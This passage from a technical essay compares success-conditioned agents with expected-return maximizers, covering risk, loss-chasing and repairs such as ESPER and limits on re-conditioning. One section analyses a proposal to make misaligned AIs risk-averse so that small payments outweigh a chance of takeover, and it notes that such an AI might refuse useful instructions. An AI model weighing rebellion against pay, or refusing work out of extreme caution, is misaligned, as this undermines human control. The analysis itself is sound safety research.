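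Paster and colleagues also tested two harder games. In one of them, Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it had a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a nearly perfect player. The other half came from a player that put every piece in that column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. The winning games therefore include both skilled and lucky play. The paper gives the Decision Transformer's best average return as 0.2 in the text, which is a win rate of about 60%, but as 0.8 in the table. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, which supports the lower figure. Conservative Q-learning scored 0.61.

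The other game was a short version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles while new tiles appear at random. The agent received a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The return-conditioned model succeeded 57% of the time and Conservative Q-learning 70%. Increasing the training data twentyfold, to five million steps, did not improve the return-conditioned model. These networks are small by current standards, but size alone would not solve the problem, because even a perfect predictor makes the same choice in the gambling task.

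### When a higher threshold helps

High thresholds are not always harmful. In 2026 Russo analysed a choice among 100 slot machine arms with returns between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, but most of their returns are near 0 or 1. The other arm averages 0.9, and its returns are rarely far from that. The prior picks all arms equally often.

A proportional label barely helps, raising the probability of the good arm only from 1% to 1.8%. A moderately high threshold separates the arms better. If all the volatile arms have the middle shape in Russo's range, a threshold of 0.85 raises that probability to 3.1%, because the good arm passes 80% of the time and the volatile arms about 25%. At a threshold of 0.99, the good arm passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile arms 6.4%, so the good arm's probability falls to 0.2%, below its 1% prior.

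Russo derived an exact formula for this trade-off in a single decision. It compares the gain in average return from any success label with the gain from a proportional label:

gain ratio = (spread of the label's success rates / spread of the proportional success rates) × correlation

The spread is the standard deviation of the success rates across actions, divided by their mean. The correlation measures whether the actions that succeed more often under the label also have higher average returns. In the running example, a target of 10 has a correlation of 1 and a spread 1.24 times that of the proportional label, so it raises the average return by 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the proportional label. A target of 40 has a spread 5.9 times that of the proportional label but a correlation of −1, so the larger spread magnifies a loss instead of a gain. The average return falls by 12.1, from 7.1 to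 −5.

Russo concludes from this that the failures people blame on luck come from a misaligned success criterion. Conditioning improves what the operator asked for, and the damage arises because the operator wanted something else. This explains the reckless failures convincingly. When the target is 40, the conditioned agent reaches it 10% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the prior.

Matching the success label to the reward does not remove the overly cautious failures. In the example with the 90% and 10% arms, the label is the reward itself, yet the agent still picks the bad arm half the time. Russo counts such cases as excessive caution, which fits his result that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. This is still a failure for an operator who needs the agent to stop picking the bad arm.

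Luck can also affect success in deterministic environments. A language model's environment is deterministic in Russo's sense because the effect of adding a word to a text is certain, but the model may not know whether its answer is true. Suppose a guess is right 30% of the time and only correct answers count as successes. "I don't know" then never succeeds, so conditioning on success eliminates the honest answer. If the label instead gave "I don't know" a 50% chance of success, conditioning would favour it over the guess.

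### Repairs that change the label

The simplest fix is the proportional label, which extends Russo's guarantee to the average return. It doesn't require a model of the environment, and engineers can avoid the noise of random labels by weighting each episode by its rescaled return.

The drawback is weak improvement, and one terrible outcome can make it weaker. If the scale has to start at −100 instead of −10, the rescaled values of the steady option and the gamble are in the ratio 110 to 95 instead of 20 to 5. The probability of gambling then falls only to 17.0% instead of 5.6%.

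Paster and colleagues proposed a stronger repair called ESPER, which replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar behaviour. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Training rewards it if the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalizes it if the cluster helps to predict what the environment does next.
2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
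3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and that average.

In the running example, ideal clusters would separate steady episodes from gambles. Every gamble, winning or losing, would be labeled −5, and every steady episode would be labeled 10. A request for 10 would then always produce the steady option. According to the theory behind the method, an agent can reliably achieve a target only if the target carries no extra information about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. A return of 40 doesn't meet this condition because only a winning gamble produces it.

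ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048, at least as high as Conservative Q-learning on all three. It also did about as well as the Decision Transformer on most of the simulated locomotion tasks, where chance matters little. However, it needs a good model of how the environment responds, and its networks train against each other in a way that is sensitive to training settings. Yang and colleagues add that it ignores randomness in the rewards and can blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. They also found an error in the original theory. Paster and colleagues corrected it, and the guarantee now requires a policy that remembers the whole episode.

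### Repairs that separate choice from chance

Another approach models the agent and the environment separately. Villaflor and colleagues trained one network to generate possible ways of driving and another to generate possible responses from the traffic. Their system predicts the return for each of up to 256 combinations and selects the way of driving whose worst predicted return is highest. In the test with the braking car, it averaged 78.5 without a crash, almost matching the best recorded driver.

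Planning for the worst case prevents gambles that depend on luck, but it also ignores probabilities. A worst-case planner would choose a certain return of 1 over a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 0. Worst-case planning also had a smaller advantage in more realistic driving. On routes through an unfamiliar simulated town, the planner completed 96.3% of trips, about the same as a Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target (96.0%), while a value-based method completed 99.0%.

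Yang and colleagues kept a single conditioned policy but restricted the information in the condition. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, summarizes the future of each episode in a code. Training requires the code to have zero mutual information with each reward and each next state, given the history and the action, so the code can carry information about the agent's future actions but not about chance outcomes. At run time the system samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and conditions the policy on the code with the highest estimate.

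Dichotomy of Control proves that a code's estimated average return equals the true average when the agent acts on that code, provided that the data reflect the real environment and training is perfect. With the 90% and 10% arms, the method came close to the best possible result. On FrozenLake, a grid where the agent may slip sideways, all methods did about equally well when the recorded behaviour was good. When 70% of it was random, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. The method remains poor at *stitching*, which means combining the good parts of different mediocre episodes.

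This repair brings back some maximization, because the system picks the code with the highest estimated average return. The prior still offers some protection. Choosing the best of K sampled codes is a form of best-of-n, so under the theorem's conditions it makes no behaviour more than K times as likely as it was in the data.

Levine corrects the problem with exponential weights by holding the dynamics fixed, so the calculation can change the probabilities of actions but not the environment's odds. The value of an action then depends on the average value of the next state instead of the logarithm of an average of exponentials. In the running example, this method multiplies each option's prior by exp(β × average return). At β = 0.1, the probability of gambling falls from 33.6% under plain exponential conditioning to 5.0%.

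The difference grows with β, because increasing β moves the repaired method toward the highest average return and plain conditioning toward the luckiest outcome. At β = 1, the repaired method gambles less than once in ten million decisions, while plain conditioning gambles almost every time.

The drawback is that the repaired method no longer just uses a predictive model to infer what happened in successful episodes. Levine concedes that it departs from the convenient framework of ordinary inference. Russo points out that practical versions solve a new control problem by repeated policy search, whereas success conditioning applies Bayes' rule once. In effect, the repaired method is an expected-return maximizer with a KL penalty that keeps it near the prior.

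### Which inference counts as planning

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues showed that researchers use the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. They differ in how they treat actions and chance:

| Type of inference | Actions | Chance outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Averaged over the prior | Averaged |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | Best choice | Best case, weighted by its probability |
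| Marginal MAP | Best fixed sequence | Averaged |
| Planning | Best response to each situation | Averaged |

Success conditioning is a form of marginal inference. MAP inference instead finds the single most probable sequence of actions and outcomes, so it chooses lucky outcomes as if they were part of the plan. Suppose outcomes are weighted by exp(0.1 × return), with no prior preference between the actions. A steady return of 10 scores exp(1), or 2.7, while winning a gamble with a 10% chance of returning 40 scores 0.1 × exp(4), or 5.5, so MAP chooses the gamble. Marginal MAP averages over luck but fixes the actions in advance, so it cannot respond to bad outcomes along the way.

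Planning inference fixes both problems, but it does not by itself remove the bias toward risk. At β = 0.1 it still selects the gamble, which has an average weight of 5.8, compared with 2.7 for the alternative. It maximizes the ordinary average return only as β approaches zero. A designer therefore has to choose both the right type of inference and how much risk to accept.

If nothing in the environment is random, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same answer. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested 5,000 small generated problems with varying amounts of randomness. Their approximate version of planning inference did best when randomness was high. Exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when randomness was low, because the approximation errors mattered more in those problems.

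In another test, the agent could give up some reward to make its environment more predictable, so that it would need to react less. Using the planning method, the agent declined and earned a reward of 1. Using a method based on marginal MAP, it accepted, because the calculation treated later reactions as impossible, and it earned 0.33. The agent could in fact react, since it replanned after every step.

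## How maximizers take risks, and how the two designs compare

A maximizer with accurate probabilities weights each outcome by its real probability, so it doesn't overestimate the chance of a lucky outcome. It can still take extreme risks. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call systems of this kind risk-neutral and criticize them for considering only the average of the possible outcomes. A risk-neutral system ranks a certain return of 10 equally with a coin toss between −1,000 and 1,020.

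### The jackpot

Suppose an agent can take a sure return of 100 or a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of returning a billion and otherwise returns nothing. The prior gives each option 50%. The gamble's average return is 1,000, so the maximizer always gambles, and it gets nothing 999,999 times in a million. It would still gamble at longer odds if the prize grew in proportion, since a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion has the same average.

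If the operator asks a success-conditioned predictor for at least 100, the sure option always succeeds, and the predictor gambles about once in a million decisions. A larger jackpot would make no difference, because a trillion counts as one success, just as 100 does. If the operator asks for at least 101, only the gamble can succeed, and the predictor always takes it.

With a proportional success label, the sure option succeeds once in ten million episodes and the gamble once in a million, so the predictor gambles 91% of the time. Because this label gives credit for average return, the predictor favors rare, large prizes, as the maximizer does. A large enough prize can outweigh a low prior for gambling. If that prior were 1%, the predictor would gamble 9% of the time, but a prize a thousand times larger would raise that to 99%.

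These figures assume that the system knows the odds. Suppose instead that it learns from 10,000 recorded episodes, half of them gambles. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the gambles won. The gamble then looks worthless, and both the maximizer and the proportional predictor take the sure 100. If the records include one win, the gamble's estimated average jumps to 200,000 and both systems gamble almost every time. Such small probabilities are hard to estimate from experience, yet the maximizer's choice depends on them. If the true chance were one in a hundred million, the gamble would average only 10, and a maximizer that overestimated the chance a hundredfold would wrongly gamble every time.

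### Success as beating a random target

A result from decision theory explains why changing the label changes the predictor's attitude to risk so much. In the standard theory, an agent gives each outcome a number, its *utility*, and picks the option with the highest average utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, consider utilities that rise with the return and have an upper and a lower limit. Rescale such a utility function U to run from 0 to 1. It then has the same form as a cumulative probability, so we can read U(x) as the probability that some random number V is no greater than x. If V is independent of the option's return R,

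E[U(R)] = P(R ≥ V)

The average utility of an option is therefore the probability that its return reaches a random target. A success label is a utility function in this sense, because labeling a return of x a success with probability U(x) is the same as drawing a random target and checking whether x reaches it.

The table applies four targets to the jackpot example. The last column describes a system that always picks the option with the higher success rate.

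| Target | Sure 100 succeeds | Gamble succeeds | Predictor gambles | Maximizer of success gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | Always | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Never |
| Fixed at 101 | Never | 1 in a million | Always | Always |
| Uniform from 0 to a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 91% | Always |
| Exponential with mean 100 | 63% | 1 in a million | 1 in 630,000 | Never |

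When the target is drawn from a uniform distribution, each extra unit of return adds the same chance of success. This gives the proportional label, so maximizing the chance of success means maximizing expected return. With a fixed target, success means reaching a return threshold.

The exponential target makes the agent cautious because its label, 1 − exp(−R/100), is *concave*, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then levels off. Low targets are the most likely, so the agent gains most by making sure of a modest return. The target exceeds 1,000 only about once in 22,000 draws, so returns beyond that add almost nothing to the label. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare a concave utility to a belief in Murphy's Law, since the agent judges its options against a pessimistic benchmark.

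They also suggest that the agent may really want to reach a fixed threshold but be unsure where it lies, with V describing that uncertainty. An operator who does not know how much to demand could choose a success label in the same way. But the target must not depend on which option the agent chooses. If the operator demanded more from an agent that gambled, the resulting ranking of options might not match any utility function.

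A mildly concave label can still favor a jackpot gamble if the prize is large enough. If success is proportional to the square root of the return, the predictor gambles only 0.3% of the time in the example. But at the same odds, a prize above 100 trillion would give the gamble a higher success rate than the sure 100. The exponential label avoids this because its scale is fixed in advance rather than set by the largest possible prize.

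### Sampling and picking

Even with the same success label, the two designs behave differently, because the maximizer always picks the highest-scoring option while the predictor samples from the options. If the jackpot were 99 million, the gamble would average 99 and the maximizer would never take it, but at 101 million it always would. The same change raises the proportional predictor's chance of taking the gamble only from 49.7% to 50.2%.

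The predictor's choices also depend on the ratio between success rates, while the maximizer's depend only on which rate is higher. Suppose some other action could return −2,000, so the operator starts the exponential label's scale there. The sure 100 and the gamble now both succeed more than 99.9999% of the time, because even a return of zero is far above the bottom of the scale. The maximizer still always takes the sure 100, but the predictor gambles half the time, as it did under the prior. A concave label makes a predictor cautious only if the risky option often fails under that label.

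### Tiny chances of huge payoffs

Philosophers disagree about whether the maximizer is wrong to choose the jackpot. They call the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any modest certainty *fanaticism*. One argument for gambling is based on repeating the choice many times. Over ten million such choices, the sure option yields a billion in total. An agent that gambles every time has a 99.995% chance of at least matching that, and on average it wins ten billion. The argument is much weaker for an agent that will face the choice only once.

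The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to cap the utility of a payoff, but this leads to strange choices too. An agent with the exponential label prefers a sure 1,000 to a 99.99% chance of a billion. It would even refuse the ten million gambles as a package, because the package has a 0.005% chance of paying nothing. Neither side has a theory that gives the intuitive answer in every case. For a designer, the more practical concern is that one badly estimated probability can determine what a fanatical system does.

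### A proposal for risk-averse AI

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes training AI systems to have the exponential kind of caution. Economists call it *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, because an agent that has it accepts the same bets however rich it is. The purpose is to make an AI with the wrong goals willing to accept a deal.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might have a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe. If it is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent the attempt. If its utility function is instead 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, an offer of $394 is enough, even if it sees only a 51% chance that people will pay as promised. The utility of $394 is the chance that it beats a random target averaging $100, which is about 98.06%. Cooperating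 therefore succeeds with probability 0.51 × 0.9806, or 50.01%, just above the 50% for a takeover. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

Small payments could also persuade a CARA agent to do work that weakens its own position. Suppose a piece of safety research would cut an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A CARA agent would do the research for $1.99, while a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe.

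The AI's level of risk aversion does not have to be exact. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would require $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for highly capable labour. But if the AI were too risk-averse, with a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

This plan relies on the AI being a maximizer, because only a maximizer would reliably choose an option that leads by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A success-conditioned predictor with the same label and equal priors would rebel half the time, and a third of the time even if payment were certain. Its safety would have to come mainly from a low prior for rebellion. If that prior were one in a thousand, the offer of $394 would keep rebellion at about 0.1%. With no offer, cooperation would never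 count as a success, so the predictor would always rebel.

In a discussion on its newsletter, Forethought similarly contrasted its form of risk aversion with quantilizers. That form of risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility, whereas how to train a quantilizer remains an open problem.

### Objections and replies

A powerful enough AI might be almost certain that a takeover would succeed, and then no payment could persuade it to make a deal instead. Forethought accepts this and aims the proposal at earlier systems, which could reveal their real goals or help with safety research in return for payment. One newsletter reader worried that such deals would prevent failed takeovers that might have served as warnings. Forethought answered that an AI paid to demonstrate its own bad goals would provide a similar warning without the damage. That seems right if people find the demonstration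 as convincing as a real attempt, which they might not.

Another worry is that an intelligent system would reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought calls the preference unwise but consistent. A CARA agent satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit it by offering trades that it accepts one by one but that leave it worse off overall. If it rejects each of several independent gambles, it also rejects all of them together, so repeating a gamble doesn't make it more willing to accept.

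CARA is much less reassuring when losses are possible. Its utility has a ceiling but no floor, so a small chance of a terrible outcome can outweigh any gain. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones gives up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with the same attitude to human welfare might refuse useful instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare, and suggests combining it with the goal of following instructions within fixed rules.

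The most serious difficulty is that developers can train the AI only on small gambles, while the plan depends on how it behaves when it has a real chance of taking over. Forethought replies that CARA is a simple pattern and that many degrees of it would work. It adds that developers can at least test whether caution learned on prizes below $1,000 extends to prizes of $100,000. But no test of this kind comes close to a real takeover opportunity.

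### Risk attitudes in current models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that language models have been moving toward risk neutrality. They offered OpenAI models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing, which has an expected value of 10. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure amounts to exact neutrality because the sure amounts were whole numbers. Newer models also gave steadier answers when the wording changed. The likely reason is that they calculate the expected value, since the older models came closer to neutrality when the format made that calculation easier.

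The models were roughly risk-neutral in small bets but more cautious in large ones. As the average value of an even bet rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash increased the discount they applied to it from about 5% to 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%. In some realistic scenarios, a low outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, and some models treated avoiding the disaster as a strict requirement. In effect, they switched from a uniform target to a fixed one. All the bets had even odds, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would respond to a jackpot.

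In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train CARA into four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to act as it would with that description in its prompt. When they changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on sample gambles. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious in every borderline case, and all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Training can change a model's attitude to risk, but not yet with much precision.

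### Choosing which tail to control

Designers can also state directly which outcomes matter. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst X% of outcomes, where the designer chooses X. At 100%, this equals the ordinary average. In the jackpot example, the worst 99% of the gamble's outcomes are all zero, so a system that maximizes CVaR at 99% leaves the jackpot out of its calculation and takes the sure 100.

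Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, made this fraction an input to a language model, so the user can set the level of caution at run time. During training they varied the fraction and rewarded the model according to the worst responses at that level, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. A small network that adjusts the model's parameters gave more reliable control than stating the level in the prompt, and one model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each level. As with the Decision Transformer, the user enters a number, but here it sets how much the bad outcomes count, so a demanding setting doesn't condition the model on good luck.

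Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, let designers choose either end of the distribution. Their method applies to models that generate things such as images and molecules. It first uses samples from the original model to find a score threshold t, and then needs only one round of training, where an earlier method needed several. To reduce bad results, the ideal trained model multiplies the prior probability of each output by

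exp(−shortfall / c)

The shortfall is how far the score falls below t, or zero if the score is at least t. The constant c depends on the size of the tail and the strength of the KL penalty. This is success conditioning in which any output that scores at least t counts as a success, and the chance of success falls exponentially as the score drops below t. To find exceptional results, the model instead gives exponentially more weight to scores as they rise above t and treats all lower scores alike.

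Seeking the upper tail makes sense when designing molecules, because chemists can discard the failures and keep the best candidate. A high score also reflects the molecule itself rather than luck. An agent in an uncertain environment has neither advantage, and even the cautious formula can favour a gamble there if a designer applies it to whole episodes. With t = 10 and c = 5, a sure return of 5 has a success rate of 37%, while a coin toss between 0 and 10 has a success rate of 57%, so conditioning favours the toss. CVaR at 50%, calculated separately for each action, is 5 for the sure option and 0 for the toss, so a system that maximizes it takes the sure 5.

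## What happens when the agent conditions again after every step

Conditioning on success can multiply the probability of an event by at most 1/P(S), but this bound covers only a single decision. Most agents make many decisions and see results in between. Such an agent can sample one whole imagined episode that ends in success and carry out the actions in it. Or it can *re-condition*, as the Decision Transformer does, by observing what happens after each action and conditioning on success again before the next.

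Conditioning on success assumes good luck that the real episode may lack. An agent that conditions again after every step conditions on success from its current state. If it has been unlucky, success is now less likely than it was at the start, and conditioning on a less likely event changes its behaviour more.

### How far behaviour can move from the prior

As before, V is the chance of success before the agent acts and Q the chance just after it acts, with the prior making any later choices. Each step multiplies the prior probability of the action by Q/V, while the environment keeps its real odds. Over an episode of T steps, the multipliers combine:

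real probability / prior probability = (Q₁/V₁) × (Q₂/V₂) × … × (Q_T/V_T)

Russo gives the rule for one step. Multiplying it along an episode is an extension of his formula, not one of his results. Since V₁ is P(S), the product can be regrouped:

real probability / prior probability = 1/P(S) × (Q₁/V₂) × (Q₂/V₃) × … × (Q_{T−1}/V_T) × Q_T

Each fraction in brackets is now the chance of success just before the environment responded divided by the chance just afterwards. It is below 1 after good luck and above 1 after bad luck.

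In a deterministic world there is no luck, so every bracket equals 1. The last factor, Q_T, is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. Every successful episode is therefore 1/P(S) times as likely as under the prior, just as it is among the imagined successes. The same is true when a language model writes an answer by itself, so conditioning on success word by word gives the same distribution of answers as sampling a whole successful answer at once. This no longer holds when search results, program outputs or a person's replies enter the text, because the model doesn't choose those words.

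Re-conditioning can be very useful in a deterministic world. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a fixed network of points, with a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal. When they conditioned it at every point on the highest return the model predicted was possible from there, it produced shortest paths, even though it was trained without expert demonstrations.

### A two-step example

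Suppose an agent has two steps in which to repair a machine. At each step the prior tries a risky procedure 10% of the time and otherwise waits. The procedure works half the time, and the episode ends when it does. Waiting achieves nothing. The prior's chance of success in a single step is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so over two steps

P(S) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

The one-shot ceiling is 1/0.0975, or a factor of 10.3.

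Under the prior, the probability that the agent tries the procedure twice is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%, because it must try, fail and try again. Among imagined successful episodes, the probability is 2.6%. It stays low because in most of these episodes the first attempt works, or the agent waits and then succeeds.

An agent that conditions again after every step tries twice much more often than one that conditions only once. At the first step, trying has a success chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, so the agent tries with probability 0.1 × 0.525/0.0975, or 53.8%. Half of those attempts fail. After a failure, V is only 0.05 and the agent can succeed only by trying again, so it does so with probability 0.1 × 0.5/0.05 = 1. It therefore tries twice in 0.538 × 0.5 = 26.9% of episodes. This is 54 times the prior probability, and more than five times the increase that the one-shot ceiling allows.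 The regrouped formula gives the same factor of 54, as 10.3 × (0.525/0.05) × 0.5, where the failed first attempt contributes a factor of 0.525/0.05 = 10.5.

Longer episodes widen the gap. With five steps, success is more likely under the prior and the one-shot ceiling falls to 4.4. But the probability of trying at all five steps, after four failures in a row, rises by a factor of roughly 1,700, from about 6 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000.

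### The cost falls outside the success event

None of this contradicts Russo's guarantee that conditioning never lowers the success rate, which rises from 9.75% to 63.5% in the two-step example. The harm is to outcomes that the success event leaves out.

If two failed attempts destroy the machine, the prior destroys it in 0.25% of episodes and the re-conditioning agent in 13.5%. An operator who counted only repairs would see the re-conditioning agent as a large improvement.

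Adding "and the machine survives" to the success event would change nothing, because every repaired machine has survived. A yes-or-no event treats all failures alike, so an agent that is about to fail has no reason to avoid a worse failure. A graded label can help. Suppose a repaired machine always counts as a success, a broken one counts half the time, and a destroyed one never does. After one failure, trying again and waiting then both have a 50% success rate, so the agent goes back to trying 10% of the time, as it would under the prior.

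An expected-return maximizer rewarded only for repairs is worse here. It tries at every opportunity, succeeds 75% of the time and destroys the machine 25% of the time. But if the designer adds a penalty for destroying the machine that is larger than the reward for a repair, it always stops after one failure.

Trained networks also have few examples to learn from of what to do after bad luck, which is when re-conditioning changes behaviour most. Only 2.6% of the successful episodes in the training data include a failed first attempt, but the acting agent is in that situation 26.9% of the time. In Russo's proof, the bound on the damage from training errors grows with the square root of this mismatch. The mismatch is a factor of 10.5 here and would be 1 in a deterministic world.

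### Bold play

Gamblers who need a fixed sum face the same pressure. In a game called red and black, a player makes even-money bets until she reaches a target or goes broke. *Bold play* means betting everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed in the 1960s that if the odds are against the player, no strategy gives her a better chance of reaching the target than bold play.

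Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares bold play with timid play, in which the player bets $1 each time. By Siegrist's formulas, a player who has $50, needs $100 and wins each bet with probability 18/38, as on an American roulette wheel, succeeds 47.4% of the time with bold play and 0.5% of the time with timid play. Timid play does worse because the casino's advantage adds up over hundreds of small bets. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* shows that bold play is still optimal in continuous-time versions of unfavourable games when playing time is limited.

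How boldly a success-conditioned predictor plays depends on its prior and on how much the strategies' success rates differ, because it doesn't search for the best strategy. Here the rates differ so much that, with a prior split evenly between the two strategies, conditioning on reaching $100 would select bold play 98.9% of the time.

When the odds are unfavourable, the agent aiming at a target is the more reckless of the two, since a maximizer of average wealth would refuse to bet at all because every bet lowers the average. When the odds favour the player, the maximizer is the more reckless one. It stakes everything on every round, because each extra dollar staked raises the average. With a 60% chance of winning each bet and ten rounds to play, it goes broke 99.4% of the time, while its average wealth grows about sixfold. Timid play is the best way to reach a target at favourable odds, and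 with small enough bets the player is almost certain to get there.

Smaller bets sometimes give the same chance of reaching the target as the largest ones. Siegrist describes infinitely many strategies that do as well as bold play in unfavourable games. Under bold play, a player with $60 who needs $100 would bet $40, but under one of the alternatives the player bets only $10 and has the same overall chance of success. An operator who cares about the size of the stakes has to build that preference into the prior or the label, because conditioning on success doesn't favour either strategy.

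### Chasing the remaining target

The Decision Transformer subtracts each reward from its target return during play. This is correct when the goal is to reach a return threshold, since an agent that needs 20 in total and already has 10 needs 10 more. But the same subtraction means that a loss raises the return the agent needs from the remaining steps.

Suppose the agent faces the earlier choice between the steady option (10 for certain) and the gamble (40 one time in ten, otherwise −10) twice, with a target of at least 20 in total. An agent that conditions exactly gambles only 3.3% of the time at the first step. If it gambles and loses, it needs 30 from the second step, which only the gamble can provide, so it always gambles again. A loss unrelated to its choices has the same effect. If the agent takes the steady 10 and then loses 20 to a power cut, it also needs 30, so it gambles.

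An expected-return maximizer doesn't chase losses in this way. Rewards already received add the same amount to every option's total, so they don't affect which option ranks highest, and the maximizer still takes the steady option after a loss.

Good luck can cause trouble too, because the Decision Transformer conditions on a return equal to the target, not at least as high. Suppose the target is 30 and the first gamble wins 40. The remaining target is then −10, which the agent can only hit by gambling again and losing, so it would gamble. If it conditioned on a total return of at least 30, every option would now succeed and it would return to its prior.

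Real networks follow their targets less closely than this. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) notes that the original Decision Transformer's actual return does not match the requested return, and proposes training that reduces the gap. Closer tracking gives the operator more control, but it could also make the agent more likely to take risks to recover losses.

A simulation in Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) suggests that re-conditioning can be harmless when the target is sensible. A shop had 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items while demand varied at random. The Decision Transformer's target began at about 184, a little below the best policy's average return of 192, and the program subtracted each sale's revenue from it. With data from a fairly good seller, the Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible average, about the same as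 plain imitation (96.8%) and more than Conservative Q-learning (92.6%). When 90% of the recorded prices were random, the Decision Transformer fell to 86%, while imitation stayed above 95%. Rawat attributes the good results to the short episodes and near-optimal data, and warns that conditioning may do worse without them.

### Lowering the target after bad luck

The most direct remedy is to write off losses. In the two-choice example, if an operator reset the remaining target from 30 to 10 after a lost gamble, the probability of gambling again would fall from 100% to 2.3%.

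To do this well, the operator has to know what is still achievable, which was already the difficulty in the driving test by Villaflor and colleagues. The operator could base the target on the model's own forecast, for example by always asking for a result in the better half of what the prior would achieve from the current situation. Each update could then at most double an action's probability, but the updates multiply, so over ten steps they could make a sequence of actions up to 1,024 times as likely.

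Switching to a proportional success label avoids loss-chasing without resets. In the two-choice example, the agent then gambles 5.6% of the time after losing a gamble and 15.7% after winning one. A loss still strengthens the next update, but that update now favours the option with the higher average return. Updates still multiply across steps, so the new label protects against bad gambles more than against rare actions with falsely high returns.

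### Committing to a plan

An agent can also condition only once. It samples one imagined successful episode and takes the actions in it as long as events match the episode. When something unexpected happens, the agent goes back to its unconditioned prior for the rest of the episode.

This restores the 1/P(S) ceiling even when the environment is random. If the agent drew its imagined episode from the prior without conditioning, following it in this way would reproduce the prior's behaviour exactly. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each imagined episode by at most 1/P(S), so it multiplies the probability of any real consequence by at most the same factor.

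The agent must return to the prior after every step, just as a driver who planned to cross on a green light should stop if the light turns red. An agent that followed its plan blindly could do things the prior would almost never do in the new situation, and the ceiling would no longer apply.

Committing to a way of acting is often better than committing to a list of actions. Villaflor and colleagues' system learns codes for driving styles, such as following another car closely or keeping a distance. If the prior is a mixture of such styles, an agent could condition once to choose a style and then respond to traffic as drivers with that style normally do. The ceiling would still hold, because conditioning raises the probability of each style by at most a factor of 1/P(S).

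ESPER, the clustering method of Paster and colleagues, provides the same protection in a different way. Its labels are meant to be independent of luck. When they are, a bad outcome doesn't change the probability that the label applies, so every bracket in the regrouped formula is 1 and an agent can re-condition any number of times without exceeding the one-shot ceiling. A trained network achieves this independence only approximately.

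### Limiting total movement

The remaining option is to let the agent condition again after every step but limit how much more likely than under the prior any episode can become. After each action, the program divides the probability the agent gave each action so far by the prior's probability for it, then multiplies these ratios. If the next update would take the product above a fixed limit, the program weakens that update. No episode, or event made up of episodes, can then be more likely than its prior probability times the limit.

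In the repair example, suppose the limit is 10.3, the same as the one-shot ceiling. Trying at the first step uses a factor of 5.4, which leaves a factor of 1.9. After a failure, the agent can raise its probability of trying again from 10% to only 19%, instead of to 100%.

| Method | Repairs the machine | Tries twice | Destroys the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 9.75% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Follow one imagined success, then the prior | 51.9% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
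| Re-condition with a total limit of 10.3 | 52.6% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Re-condition freely | 63.5% | 26.9% | 13.5% |
| Maximize the chance of repair | 75% | 50% | 25% |

With the limit in place, the agent keeps most of its improvement over the prior. Removing the limit raises the repair rate by about 11 percentage points and multiplies the destruction rate by five.

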